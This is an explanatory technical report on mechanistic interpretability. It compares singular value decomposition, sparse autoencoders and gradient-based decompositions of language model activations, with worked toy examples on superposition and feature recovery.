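# Sparse autoencoders, singular value decomposition and gradient methods compared as ways of finding interpretable components in language models

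## What is being decomposed, and what is a component?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. To do this, it computes long vectors, which have thousands of numerical entries each in larger models. Engineers specify the training procedure but don't choose what the entries mean, so nobody knows their meanings beforehand. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these vectors and the computations that produce them. Much of the work is splitting the vectors into parts that a person can name.

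This report compares three families of decomposition methods. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix method, finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of a set of vectors; on data with the average removed, it is the same as principal component analysis (PCA). It is the oldest of the three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991 to follow them through a sentence. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each vector from a few of them. By mid-2024 researchers were running them on models with billions of parameters. The third family applies SVD or clustering to gradients instead of to the vectors themselves. Gradients measure how the model's error or its later computation would change if a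 vector changed slightly.

### From text to a vector

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds two things to the vector at every token position. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each position alone. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

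hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where hˡ is the vector after layer l, aˡ the attention output and fˡ the feed-forward output. Layers only ever add, so the vector is a running total of everything so far, and it goes by the name of the residual stream. After the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position: a single point in R^d, the space of all lists of d real numbers.

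In an example from Rai and colleagues, the activation for the token "dog" may hold "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" at once. There is no reason to expect each property to have its own entry among the d numbers in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out individual entries. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would produce the same outputs with completely different activation entries. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument for word embeddings and conclude that one should look for a direction, which may point anywhere in the space.

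The linear representation hypothesis is that a property corresponds to a direction and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including properties spread over several interacting subspaces. All the methods compared here assume this hypothesis. They return straight directions regardless of how the model represents information, so they would probably split something stored along a curve into several pieces.

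### One equation for all the methods

Run the model over n tokens, record the activation at one chosen layer for each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Every method then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to X:

X ≈ CD

D has k rows, each a direction in R^d. These are the components, and D as a whole is the dictionary. C has n rows and k columns, and its entries are the coefficients. For a single activation x, with v₁ to vₖ for the rows of D, the equation reads

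x ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) illustrates the shapes of X, C and D with an analysis of the chess program AlphaZero. The analysis used 10,000 positions with 64 squares each and a vector of 256 numbers per square, so X was 640,000 by 256. With 36 components, C was 640,000 by 36 and D was 36 by 256.

This framing predates its use on language models. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, wrote PCA, clustering and sparse coding as one problem, minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, with the dictionary restricted to an allowed set. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, applied the same formulation to the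 activations of image classifiers.

The equation alone does not determine C and D, because for any invertible k × k matrix M, the tables CM and M⁻¹D have the same product. For example, the activation (2, 2) is twice (1, 0) plus twice (0, 1), but it is also about 2.83 times a single unit direction at 45 degrees, and both descriptions satisfy the equation equally well. The components a method finds therefore depend mostly on the restrictions it places on C and D.

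| Method | What a row of C may hold | What D must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | a single 1, all else zero | each component is the average of a cluster |
| SVD, PCA | any numbers, positive or negative | perpendicular unit directions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or positive numbers | zero or positive entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | few non-zero numbers, normally positive, which a trained encoder computes | usually unit length |

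*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) gives nearly the same list and says that the coefficients are non-negative in every case. This is wrong for PCA, which requires perpendicularity in D but lets the coefficients in C take either sign, as Fel and colleagues had noted two years earlier.

Comparing methods on the same data shows how much the restrictions matter. Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and K-means on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and K-means at 0.66. But none of PCA's coefficients were zero, compared with 44% for NMF and 95% for K-means. PCA's directions also changed the most when the extraction was repeated on different subsets of the images. The exact figures may not carry over to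 text, but PCA's low error would, because PCA has the loosest restrictions of the three.

Besides the restriction on coefficients, the methods differ in the number of components, k, and in the matrix they use as X. SVD can return at most d components, whereas clustering and sparse autoencoders can return many more. The matrix does not have to contain activations.

### Gradients and Jacobians

A derivative measures how sensitive one quantity is to small changes in another. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, h = (2, 5), and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next token, is L = h₁² + 0.1·h₂. Raising h₁ by 0.01 increases L by about 0.04, four times the change in h₁. Raising h₂ by 0.01 increases L by 0.001, a tenth of the change in h₂. These two sensitivities, (4, 0.1), form the gradient. The second entry of h is larger, but changing it slightly barely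 affects the loss. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, criticise ordinary sparse autoencoders on these grounds, because they use only the sizes of activations and so tend to neglect properties that have small values but strongly influence the output.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compare three signals in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. The first is the activation h itself. The second is the activation gradient, ∂L/∂h, which measures how sensitive L is to each entry of h and so also has length d. The third is the parameter gradient, ∂L/∂θ, which measures how sensitive L is to each of the model's weights θ, or a chosen subset of them, and can be much longer. Stacking activation gradients from n tokens gives an n × d matrix that can replace X directly. Stacking parameter gradients gives a matrix with longer rows, and a component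 is then a direction in the space of weights.

Gradients depend on which next word is counted as correct, while activations do not. If either "he" or "she" could come next in a sentence, the model's activation just before that word is the same in both cases, but each word gives a different loss and so a different gradient. Drechsel and Herbold use this difference between gradients to build a component for a concept they have chosen in advance. To get a comparable difference from activations, they have to put the word into the text first.

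A Jacobian is what the gradient becomes when the output is a vector rather than one number. For an earlier activation h and a later one h′, it is the table J with entries

Jᵢⱼ = ∂h′ᵢ/∂hⱼ

and a small change δ in h produces a change of about Jδ in h′. Suppose h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₁·h₂). At h = (2, 5) this is (7, 10), and J has rows (1, 1) and (5, 2). Nudging h₁ by 0.01 moves h′ to (7.01, 10.05), as the first column of J predicts. If the loss depends on h only by way of h′, the two kinds of derivative link up through the chain rule: ∂L/∂h = Jᵀ ∂L/∂h′.

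In a real transformer, a small change at one position also affects every later position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* handles this by averaging the Jacobian from each layer to the last layer, across positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one d × d matrix per layer. This matrix can be decomposed directly as J ≈ CD. The rows of D are directions in the earlier activation, and the columns of C are the directions they affect in the later activation.

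All of these quantities describe small nudges. A large push along the same direction may do something else.

### Superposition

R^d contains at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a model of ordinary text plausibly needs to represent far more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent them with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and the number of these grows exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap slightly, the properties interfere with each other. For example, two unit directions 80 degrees apart have a dot product of 0.17, so when the first property is present at strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives 0.17 even if the second property is absent. If properties are seldom active together, these false readings stay few and small, and the network can remove them with a nonlinear step.

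Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest, much as PCA would have done. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

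Later theory has made the counting more exact. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates storing a property along a direction from reading it back with a linear operation, and finds that exponentially many properties can be both stored and read when few are active per input. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes superposed properties that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. Taking the dot product of an activation with a component is a linear operation, so in practice it cannot recover properties that need a nonlinear decoder.

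Whether large language models use superposition to any great extent remains unproven. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when there are no more properties than neurons. They add that dictionary learning, the general name for methods like sparse autoencoders, can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Finding such directions with an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that a model uses superposition.

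The choice of method depends partly on how many features one assumes there are, and Hänni and colleagues divide the field on this basis. If the true number is at most d, SVD and NMF are natural tools. If it is larger, a method needs k > d components. Almost any d directions can be combined to give almost any activation, so a dictionary with more than d of them allows infinitely many exact decompositions, and the method needs a way to choose among them. The usual choice is a sparse decomposition, which writes x using few components, on the theory that few properties apply to any one piece of text.

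### What a component is for

A component is any direction the algorithm returns, while a feature is a property that the model represents. Whether a component matches a feature is an empirical question, and the tests depend on what the component will be used for.

The first aim is to rebuild activations, so CD should lie close to X, as measured by squared error. The second is to understand the model, so a person should be able to say what a component's coefficient tracks. A common test is detection, which checks whether the coefficient separates text where a concept is present from text where it is absent. The third aim is control. In an intervention, someone adds the component to the activation in mid-computation, or removes it, and checks whether the output changes as expected.

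Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem like mixtures, yet the mixtures rebuild activations just as well, because of the same freedom shown with the matrix M above. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores reconstruction separately from interpretability because improving reconstruction can reduce interpretability.

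Components that help us understand a model may not help us control it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that seeing when a component is active does not establish that it contributes to anything, and that one has to intervene and measure the effect to find out. According to *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), components learned through reconstruction training "need not be causally useful for steering". Across 15 tasks and ten models, Drechsel and Herbold found that directions from activations were best at detection, while directions from gradients were best at intervention.

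Some of the disagreement in the field is about how to define a feature. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that activations encode, so detecting the property in the activations could in principle confirm a feature. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept. Under their definition, a direction that detects the concept perfectly would not qualify if shifting activations along it had no effect.

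### Three directions in a plane

It helps to have a case where the right answer is available beforehand, which it never is in a language model. Let d = 2, and let there be three features whose directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Exactly one feature is active in each activation, always at strength 1, and each of the three features is active in a third of the activations. X may have thousands of rows, but only three of them are distinct. The three directions add up to zero, so the average activation is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2, so they interfere heavily.

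This is a minimal case of superposition, with three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found triangles among the arrangements their networks learned. The example is simpler than real cases, in which features overlap and vary in strength, and some are far more common than others. The three features here are equally frequent so that no direction stands out merely because it appears more often. X has an exact factorisation with k = 3, in which D holds the three directions and each row of C has a single 1. A method receives only X, without the labels or the number of features, and is judged by how close its dictionary comes to v₁, v₂ and v₃.

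## What does singular value decomposition of activations find?

Singular value decomposition writes the activation matrix X as a product of three matrices:

X = UΣVᵀ

The components are the d columns of V, v₁ to v_d, which are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. Σ is a diagonal matrix containing the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0. U has a row for each token, and multiplying it by Σ gives each token's coefficients. In the notation X ≈ CD, C is UΣ and D is Vᵀ, and the product equals X exactly when all d components are kept.

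Because the components are perpendicular, the coefficient of vᵢ in an activation x is the dot product x·vᵢ. Summing the square of this coefficient over all n tokens gives σᵢ², so a large singular value means the activations extend far along vᵢ.

### Covariance and the effect of centring

PCA reaches the same directions by way of the covariance matrix. Subtract the average activation μ from every row of X, then form S = XᵀX/n. This d × d matrix has the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariances between entries elsewhere. Substituting the factorisation, and using the fact that UᵀU is the identity matrix, gives

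S = VΣ²Vᵀ/n

The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S scales without rotating. The eigenvalue λᵢ = σᵢ²/n is the variance of the activations along vᵢ. PC1 is v₁, the direction of greatest variance.

If we don't subtract the mean, XᵀX/n equals S + μμᵀ, and the extra term pulls v₁ toward the average. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances 4 and 1, and their average is (0, 10). After centring, PC1 is (1, 0). Without centring, the mean square is 4 along the first axis and 1 + 100 = 101 along the second, so the first singular vector is (0, 1). This vector points toward the average activation and doesn't show how the activations differ from each other. X is centred from here on, but a few tokens with enormous activations can still dominate PC1.

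Some analysts also divide each entry by its standard deviation. Pinto and Dias (2026), in *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations*, stress that this changes the matrix and can completely change the result. In the example above, it turns S into the identity matrix, which has no preferred direction. Standardising makes sense when the entries are in different units, like height and income. It is harder to justify in the residual stream, where individual entries have no special status.

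### Why the top k directions reconstruct best

Choose any k perpendicular unit directions. By Pythagoras, the squared length of an activation splits into the part those directions capture and the squared error they leave. The total doesn't depend on the choice, so minimising the error is the same as maximising the captured variance. For a single unit direction w, the captured variance is

wᵀSw = λ₁(w·v₁)² + λ₂(w·v₂)² + … + λ_d(w·v_d)²

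The squared dot products add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is at most λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when w = v₁. Repeating the argument among directions perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂, and so on. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives PCA in a similar way.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no product CD with k components comes closer to X in squared error than the top k singular vectors with their coefficients, even if the components in D need not be perpendicular. The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. For example, if the variances along three singular vectors are 6, 3 and 1, keeping the first leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and keeping the first two leaves 10%.

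But reconstruction only determines the subspace that the k directions span. Rotating the two directions with variances 6 and 3 by 45 degrees within their plane gives two directions with variance 4.5 each and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026), in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks*, prove that every such rotation of the top k reconstructs the activations equally well. To single out the singular vectors, they add a nested requirement that the first direction be the best single direction, the first two the best pair, and so on. If the singular values are all different, only the singular vectors satisfy this requirement, up to sign. The requirement depends only on variance, so it doesn't favour directions that a person could name.

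### Two features at 60 degrees

Let d = 2 and let there be two features with unit directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart. Their strengths a₁ and a₂ vary independently, each with average 0 and variance 1, and each activation is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. There is no superposition here, since two features fit in two dimensions. The covariance matrix is

S = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

To find its eigenvectors, multiply it by the sum of the two features. The dot product f₁·f₂ is 1/2, so

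S(f₁ + f₂) = (1 + ½)f₁ + (½ + 1)f₂ = 1.5(f₁ + f₂)

and in the same way S(f₁ − f₂) = 0.5(f₁ − f₂). The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. PC1 points along f₁ + f₂, halfway between the features and 30 degrees from each, and captures 75% of the variance. PC2 points along f₁ − f₂.

Both directions are mixtures of the two features, like "cat + car" and "cat − car", so neither is a feature itself. Raising a₁ by 1 raises the PC1 coefficient by 0.87 and the PC2 coefficient by 0.5, while raising a₂ by 1 raises the first by 0.87 and lowers the second by 0.5. A PC1 coefficient of 0.87 alone therefore doesn't show whether it came from the first feature, the second, or half of each. Ignoring sign, each component's coefficient has a correlation of 0.71 with each feature's strength, so neither component tracks one feature more closely than the other. Keeping only PC1 puts both features on the same line. Pinto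 and Dias include a similar case in their test scenarios, in which a projection reduces a 60-degree angle to 0 degrees.

The principal components still mix two equally variable features when the features overlap less. If the features are at an angle θ, the eigenvalues are 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ, but the eigenvectors are still the sum and the difference of the features. For example, when the features are 89 degrees apart, PC1 lies 44.5 degrees from both.

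Unequal variances help recover at least the larger feature. If the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, with 60 degrees still between them, PC1 comes within 7 degrees of f₁. But PC2 must be perpendicular to PC1, so it ends up 37 degrees away from f₂. An early component can therefore be close to a feature while the perpendicularity requirement forces later components away from the other features.

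Correlation between features causes the same problem as overlap. If two features, which might be "dog" and "pet", have perpendicular directions and variance 1, but their strengths have a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are again 1.5 and 0.5, and the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference. Barez and colleagues list both problems among PCA's limitations, since features in practice correlate and partly overlap. They add that much of the interesting information depends on the region of activation space or the context, which variance over the whole dataset does not capture.

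Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a broader objection to both PCA and sparse autoencoders. It argues that methods that look at activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations, which may not be the features that the model uses in its computations. In the 60-degree case, for example, the activations vary most along f₁ + f₂, but a later layer could read f₁ and f₂ separately, and X would contain no evidence that it does.

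### When singular values are equal, or nearly so

For the previous section's triangle of three equally frequent features, the covariance matrix is

S = ⅓(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ) = ½I

where v₁ to v₃ are the three feature directions and I is the identity matrix. The variance is 1/2 in every direction. Both singular values are the same, every unit vector is an eigenvector, and any perpendicular pair is a correct answer. Which pair the software prints depends on its algorithm and on rounding.

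Small changes in the sample, rather than the features themselves, determine which directions SVD returns. If a sample of 3,000 tokens contains the first feature 1,010 times and the other two 995 times each, PC1 is (1, 0), which is exactly the first feature. If the counts are 990, 1,005 and 1,005 instead, PC1 is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first feature. At most one component can match a feature in any sample, because the components are perpendicular to each other and no two of the features are. The two components still reconstruct every activation perfectly, and SVD cannot return a third in two dimensions.

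Eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal in real data, but nearly equal ones have much the same effect. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0.99, and sampling noise adds 0.01 to the off-diagonal entries of S. The eigenvectors turn by 22.5 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, the same noise turns them by about 0.6 degrees. The rotation depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between the eigenvalues, and Davis and Kahan proved a general bound of this kind in 1970. More data reduces the noise, but *Multi-context principal component analysis* (2026) notes that distinguishing the directions of two similar eigenvalues takes a very large number of samples.

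A subspace can be well determined even when the individual vectors that span it are not. Pinto and Dias give an example with four eigenvalues, λ₁ > λ₂ = λ₃ > λ₄. The data determine PC1 and PC4 individually, but for PC2 and PC3 they determine only the plane that contains both. The matrix v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ, which projects an activation onto that plane, stays the same however one rotates the axes within it. *SuperPCA* (2026) reports a compatible result for noisy data, where the subspace of the leading eigenvectors holds much of the signal long before the individual eigenvectors stabilize.

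A language model's activations have thousands of singular values, so many neighbouring values are probably close in size. This makes a label such as "component 212 is about legal text" risky, because another sample of text could mix component 212 with 211 and 213. Claims about a whole block of neighbouring components are safer, and anyone labelling a single component ought to check that it reappears in other samples.

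### When singular vectors do match features

The same algebra shows when SVD succeeds. If the feature directions f₁, f₂, … are perpendicular and their strengths are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

S = λ₁f₁f₁ᵀ + λ₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …

where λᵢ is now the variance that feature i contributes. This is already an eigendecomposition, so the features are eigenvectors. If the variances also differ, they are the only ones, and SVD returns the features themselves. Superposition rules out the first condition.

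The most developed theory of matches between singular vectors and features is in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), which decomposes the weights of attention heads rather than activations. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block. It scores how strongly the token with activation r should draw on the token with activation s as rᵀΩs, where Ω is a matrix of learned weights. The left singular vectors of Ω are directions in the space of r, and the right singular vectors are directions in the space of s.

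Their main theorem covers a head that learns to attend when one particular feature x₁ is present in r and another, y₁, is present in s. After ideal training, Ω has a single non-zero singular value. Its left singular vector points along Σ_X⁻¹x₁, where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features x that can occur in r, and its right singular vector has the same form for y₁ and s. The inverse corrects for overlap between features. For the two features at 60 degrees, a head that detects f₁ would have a singular vector 30 degrees from f₁ and perpendicular to f₂. This vector is a good detector of f₁ because f₂ cannot trigger it, but it does not point in the direction of f₁.

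When the features spread evenly through the space, as they do in the triangle, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vectors of the attention matrix Ω match x₁ and y₁ exactly. The singular vectors of the activations are arbitrary in this case, but those of Ω are not, because training has made Ω respond to only one pair of features.

Franco and colleagues also trained small models in which both the features and the weights could change. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head trained to respond to 20 pairs of them, all 40 features of interest lined up with singular vectors. This was possible because those features became nearly perpendicular during training, and because the target values decreased steadily from one pair to the next, which kept the singular values distinct. With equal targets, a rotated set of singular vectors would have fitted just as well.

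The evidence from real models is weaker. The theorem for features that are only roughly even requires a deviation below 1/2 on the paper's scale, but Franco and colleagues measured 10 to 55 for GPT-2, using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a stand-in for the unknown features. In a small model with deviations in that range, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, so the two can match even when the theorem's condition isn't met. In the language model Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's attention to a token on a task about choosing the right name, and the pattern disappeared when the singular vectors were randomly rotated. We would expect this if singular vectors matched features, but nobody could check the features directly.

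None of this applies to the SVD of activations, because the covariance of activations depends on how often and how strongly features occur, whereas a head's weights depend on which features the head uses.

### Cost, uniqueness and ranking

SVD has practical advantages whether or not its components are features. It requires no training, and one pass over the activations is enough to compute S, which has about 17 million entries for d = 4,096. Standard software can then find the components. Power iteration is a simple way to find PC1. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by S and rescales it to length 1. In the 60-degree example, each round shrinks the unwanted PC2 part threefold relative to PC1, so five rounds reduce it by a factor of 243. With eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, the same reduction takes about 275 rounds. In the triangle example, where S = ½I, the procedure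 returns its random starting direction.

When the singular values differ, two people who decompose the same activations get the same components, apart from sign. Training a network doesn't guarantee this. Schreiber and colleagues trained a plain linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input using only matrix multiplications, on 10,000 points from a three-dimensional ellipsoid. The best possible solution is the PCA subspace, but the network's first direction lined up reasonably well with the first principal component in only two of seven runs.

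SVD ranks its components only by variance, so one can cut the list anywhere and know exactly how much variance is lost. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues suggests a natural place to cut. But high variance doesn't guarantee that a component is meaningful. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes SVD's components as directions "of decreasing variance, not of guaranteed semantics". Rare features also tend to rank low. A feature present at strength 1 in half of all tokens has a variance of 0.25, while one present at the same strength in one token out of a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. The rare feature would need to be about 16 times as strong to rank equally, whatever its effect on the model's output when it appears.

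## What does a sparse autoencoder find?

A sparse autoencoder drops SVD's requirement that components be perpendicular, and with it the limit of d components. Instead, each activation may use only a few of them. The network has two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into k coefficients, and a decoder adds up k directions in those amounts to give a reconstruction x̂:

cᵢ = σ(wᵢ·(x − b) + βᵢ)

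x̂ = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

The directions v₁ to vₖ are the rows of D, and b is a learned offset that plays roughly the same role as the mean in PCA. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. SVD computes each coefficient by projecting the activation onto the component itself. An SAE instead projects it onto a separate direction wᵢ and adds a number βᵢ. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call each learned direction a latent. Their SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models have between about 16,000 and a million latents, for activations with fewer than 5,000 entries.

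Training adjusts all these numbers by gradient descent to reduce, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(c)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(c) is larger when the coefficients are less sparse, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to error.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Early SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients. The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of the coefficients as well as their number. Suppose an activation is s times a latent's unit direction, the latent's coefficient is c, and the penalty has weight λ. The loss is (s − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature present at strength 1 gets a coefficient of only 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested trained SAEs for this shrinkage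 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the same latents active and calculated the best coefficients for them. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these were larger on average than the original coefficients.

Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every vᵢ would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training usually prevents this by holding each vᵢ at length 1.

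Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the K largest readings for each activation and sets the rest to zero. K is far smaller than the dictionary size k. With TopK, the loss is the squared error alone, and they found no systematic shrinkage in the coefficients. Every token gets exactly K latents, however simple or complicated it is, which they think is probably not ideal.

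*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of non-zero coefficients, so it doesn't depend on their size. In the one-latent case, switching the latent on removes an error of s² and adds a penalty of λ. This lowers the loss when s² is greater than λ, and the coefficient is then the full s.

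The threshold helps with interference, such as the false reading of 0.17 between two directions 80 degrees apart. A ReLU keeps this reading because it is positive. Setting βᵢ to −0.17 removes it but also lowers every true reading by 0.17, whereas a threshold of 0.2 removes it and leaves a true reading of 1 unchanged.

Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change with the threshold, using readings close to it. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same average number of active latents (L0).

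With all three methods the coefficients are normally zero or positive, so a property that varies in two opposite directions needs two latents.

### One activation and three latents

The triangle of three features in two dimensions, where SVD could return only two arbitrary directions, is easy for an SAE. Give it three latents that read and write along v₁, v₂ and v₃, a ReLU, and no offsets. Now feed in an activation that contains only the second feature, x = (−0.5, 0.87). The three readings are

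v₁·x = −0.5

v₂·x = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

v₃·x = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5

The ReLU turns these into the coefficients (0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 1 × v₂, which equals x. The other two features work the same way. All the interference in the triangle is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

Other dictionaries also rebuild these activations perfectly. One such dictionary has the three directions rotated by 60 degrees, to 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The first feature, (1, 0), is then the sum of the directions at 60 and 300 degrees, and an encoder with suitable weights can compute this. The error is still zero, but each activation needs two latents instead of one, and the coefficients add up to 2 instead of 1. Both the L1 and L0 penalties are therefore lower for the original dictionary.

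If the coefficients on a set of unit directions add up to t, the resulting vector can't be longer than t, and it has length t only if all the active directions point the same way. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when the dictionary has a latent pointing exactly along each activation. With three latents and three distinct activations, the latents must be v₁, v₂ and v₃, in any order. With TopK, the rotated dictionary fails at K = 1 but does as well as the true one at K = 2, because the loss contains only the reconstruction error.

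The triangle is easy partly because its features appear one at a time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same geometry in which all three features are present at once, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The activation is 0.7v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.3v₃ = (0.3, 0.17), and the readings are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The SAE recovers the first feature at less than half its strength and misses the other two.

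Some of this is unavoidable. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, and no method could distinguish the two cases. But the SAE doesn't find this sparser description either, because its encoder takes one dot product per latent and applies a cut-off, without searching for the best combination.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem goes away when features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one. If the features' directions also have no positive overlap and there are as many latents as features, the best SAE is unique and recovers the features. Language models are probably far from this limit, since many SAEs in use have around 50 or 60 active latents per token.

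### K-means, local PCA and what lies between them

K-means clustering is the sparsest case, with one active component per activation and a coefficient that is always 1. The algorithm starts with k points called centroids, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The final centroids are the dictionary. On the triangle with k = 3, the best solution is again v₁, v₂ and v₃.

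K-means does worse when features vary in strength or occur together. If a feature sometimes appears at strength 0.5, k-means needs another centroid for it, whereas an SAE can use the same latent with a smaller coefficient. Ten features that are independently present or absent produce 1,024 combinations. K-means would need a centroid for each one to reconstruct them all exactly, while ten latents might be enough for an SAE.

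*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows in what sense an SAE is a generalised k-means. Both methods divide activation space into regions, which for an SAE are defined by the set of active latents. Within a region, the SAE's output is a fixed linear function of x plus a constant, whereas the k-means output is just a constant, the centroid.

Budd and colleagues then ask what the best reconstruction would be if each region could have any linear function, with a penalty of λ per component. They prove that it is k-means with a local PCA in each region. This method averages the activations in each region, runs PCA on those activations alone, and keeps the components whose variance exceeds λ. An SAE with the same regions and the same number of components in each cannot have a lower squared error.

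The SAE loses accuracy because all regions share one dictionary, whereas local PCA builds a new set of components for each region. But this sharing also makes an SAE useful for interpretation, because a latent has the same direction wherever it is active. In local PCA, the first coefficient in one region is unrelated to the first coefficient in another, so a person would have to label every region separately.

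The experiment accompanying the theorem used 100 points in a plane, in three clusters: 40 along a noisy horizontal line, 30 in a dense square and 30 along a noisy diagonal. Budd and colleagues compared k-means with three centroids, the same k-means plus one local principal component per cluster, and TopK SAEs with K = 1 or K = 3. The SAEs' error was consistently between those of the other two methods.

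This agrees with the theorem but is only a weak test of it. The SAEs had 80 latents for 100 points, while k-means had three centroids, and k-means with 80 centroids would have had almost no error. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an SAE with many regions has higher error than a local PCA with three. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, where an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 covers the whole space with latents and reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals no structure.

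### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to combine separate features into one latent. Suppose the features "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular unit directions f and g, and the activation for the token "lion" is f + g. Two separate latents reconstruct it with an L0 of 2 and coefficients that add up to 2. A single latent along f + g reconstructs it equally well with an L0 of 1 and a coefficient of about 1.41, because each latent's direction has unit length. Both the L0 and L1 penalties are therefore lower for the single latent.

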